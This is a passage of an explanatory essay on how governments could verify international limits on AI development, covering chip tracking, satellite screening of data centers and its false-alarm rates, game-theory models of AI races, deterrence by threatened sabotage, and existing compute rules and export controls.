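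A whistleblower program works better when the monitored country cooperates, for example by letting employees meet inspectors regularly in person. National intelligence agencies don't need that cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But a government may not want to reveal how it knows something, which makes its claims hard for others to check. The RAND paper suggests that smaller countries might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has its own reasons to catch the other.

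### Tracking buildings or tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than searching for data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the start. Most data centers contain no AI chips, and governments may refuse to open those that handle secret work. Developers can also train one model at several sites, so a group of smaller data centers may matter as much as one large one.

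The RAND paper suggests that looking for buildings could be enough if an agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, since it calculates that 50,000 H100s need about 65 megawatts. But any fixed limit becomes less useful as algorithms improve. The paper cites an estimate that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The limit would have to keep falling to cover models of the same ability, and inspectors would have to visit more and more sites. The paper concludes that verification can't keep a given ability out of reach forever, but can help governments understand the most advanced systems and prepare for them before they spread.

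Tracking buildings and tracking chips complement each other. An inspector who did both could look for mismatches, such as a large, well-cooled building with no reported chip shipments, or a large chip shipment with no known destination.

### Why one source isn't enough

Undeclared sites are probably rare, so even an accurate method may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there are 500 large sites, about the number of data centers above 10 megawatts that Scher and Thiergart cite worldwide, and five contain undeclared AI compute. An analyst screens all 500 with satellite images, using a method that detects 90 percent of the undeclared sites but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On average, the analyst would flag about 25 sites wrongly and four or five correctly.

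On average, the screen flags 4.5 of the 5 undeclared sites and about 25 of the 495 ordinary ones, so only 15 percent of the flagged sites are undeclared. If no undeclared sites existed, the screen would still flag 25 sites.

Suppose the analyst checks every flagged site against a second source, such as supplier records, that catches 80 percent of undeclared sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary ones. How much this second check helps depends on whether the two sources are wrong about the same sites.

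| Evidence required | Undeclared sites flagged | Ordinary sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 4.5 | 25 | 15 percent |
| Images and an independent second source | 3.6 | 1.2 | 74 percent |
| Images and a source that repeats half of the mistakes | 3.6 | 12 | 23 percent |

A second source helps much less if it fails in the same cases as the first. Two analysts who study the same photograph may both mistake a factory for a data center. Chip deliveries and staff interviews are better second sources because they don't depend on how the building looks.

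Requiring both sources also means the analyst misses more of the 5 undeclared sites, 1.4 on average instead of 0.5. An inspecting body could avoid the extra misses by visiting all 29 or so sites that the images flag, which is far easier than visiting 500.

The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. At 15 percent, an inspector has good reason to ask questions but not to shut anything down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists steps for unclear findings, starting with a request for an explanation, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks in the places concerned, a temporary pause in the use of some chips, and partial penalties.

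### When visibility calms a race

Better monitoring can also change what countries and companies decide to build. In the earlier two-firm race, the first investment came sooner when the firms could see each other. But a country can't trust a rival's promise of restraint if it can't check whether the rival is keeping it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that would harm both states. The outcome depends mainly on how bad they think the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, and on how far ahead one of them is.

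The model gives four possible situations. It doesn't include monitoring, so the last column of the table is an inference from the states' incentives.

| What the states want | What they do | Likely effect of better monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Both fear catastrophe far more than losing | Both pause | Little |
| Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Makes a joint pause easier |
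| The leader fears catastrophe, but the state behind sees a chance to overtake | The leader pauses and the other races | Exposes the race but gives the state behind no reason to stop |
| Both fear losing more than catastrophe | Both race | May speed up the race |

The last situation is most common when the states are almost level. Roussel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely, because each side neglects safety to stay ahead. Their paper is a preprint, and the 15 percent risk is an assumption based on expert surveys.

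Monitoring also has to be fast enough. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the usual case for racing using payoffs that only rank the outcomes. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, arguing that racing is more dangerous and winning less valuable than supporters of racing think.

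Treating the same numbers as yearly payoffs over ten years shows what detection adds. A country that keeps its promise gets 30 in total if the other does too. One that secretly races gets 4 a year until its rival notices and responds, then 2 a year, so it gains more by racing only if it stays unnoticed for more than five years. But if two years of secret racing would give it a permanent lead worth 4 a year, its rival would have to notice within that time, which is about how long it takes to build a gigawatt site.

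Visibility is therefore most likely to speed up a race when being first brings a large reward and neither side has agreed to hold back. It is most likely to support restraint when both sides prefer to hold back together and each can detect cheating before it gives the other a lasting lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that may stop, a moderate improvement in detection can make cooperation harder when trust is low, though a large one makes it easier.

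A treaty body could collect each country's declarations in confidence and tell the others only whether it had stayed within its limit. Rivals would then know that the agreement was holding without learning when each new group of chips would come into use. This secrecy would work better for chips than for buildings, because anyone can buy satellite images of a gigawatt site.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

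Some strategists would rely on threats instead of an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country racing to build superintelligence endangers every other country, because it may dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system and puts everyone at risk if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data center. They argue that if every country expects this response, none will dare to try.

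*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the leading AI powers already deter one another, because a state that tried to dominate AI would risk having its projects sabotaged by rivals. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that countries make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and let others see what is happening inside them.

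The threat works only if rivals can discover a project, identify it correctly, decide what to do and prepare to act before it succeeds. Colossus 2 went from cleared land to first operation in eight months, which would leave little time for these steps. A training run takes place inside a finished building and may start with no visible change, so a government that relied on images alone could know about the data center for years and still miss the project it feared.

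One of the main objections in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is that the arrangement can be stable only while countries can see each other's projects clearly and disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but either could change. Security would also have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep AI systems away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to observe and interfere.

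Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by including transparency among their conditions. But rivals willing to open their data centers to each other would already have much of what they need for an agreement, and the threat might then serve mainly to enforce it.

Another objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in this scenario, although they expect the scenario to slow AI development and require little cooperation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to advanced AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that a country may start a preventive war if it expects a rival to gain complete dominance through AI, but they consider carefully designed deterrence a possible alternative to racing. The clear warnings and remote data centers that Hendrycks and colleagues propose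 should make escalation less likely and less deadly, but the target could still choose to retaliate.

False alarms are more dangerous when a government responds with sabotage than under a treaty, where an inspector who visits the wrong building wastes a day. In the example with 500 sites, a government that sabotaged every site flagged by the images would hit five or six ordinary ones for each undeclared one. Even with a second, independent source, about one target in four would be a mistake. A country that expected to be a target would also have reason to build faster, so that others had less time to stop it.

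Governments would also have to agree on what they were trying to deter. Any large data center could help train a dangerous system, but most of its work may be harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues say that defining thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects are among the problems with no purely technical solution. Without a clear threshold, a country can't know which project would provoke an attack, so the threat may fail to deter the projects that matter most.

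### Rules that reveal compute

Some governments have rules that refer to compute, but they don't necessarily learn about data centers from them. Scher and Thiergart note that the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order both set thresholds for the computation used to train a model. Because these thresholds apply to models, a developer could build a gigawatt site without coming near one until training began. The American order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

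Export controls can reveal where chips go. In 2025 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The paper suggests that reliable checks on how buyers use their chips could replace some of these broad restrictions. Data center owners abroad would then have a commercial reason to accept monitoring, because it would let them buy chips they otherwise couldn't get.

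Public calls for restraint have mostly been about models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Over 30,000 people signed it. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the institute, cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans took a similar view on safety.

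Critics reply that a country that stops alone will only fall behind. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that shortly after the 2025 statement, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause can still be in each country's interest if both fear the consequences enough, but they acknowledge that it could be impractical without a way to verify it.

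Counting data centers would do little to verify a pause on training more capable models. A country that stopped training them could still build data centers, because it would need compute to serve customers of its existing models. A limit on new data centers would be easier to check from outside, but training could continue on existing chips, and the limit would also restrict harmless uses.
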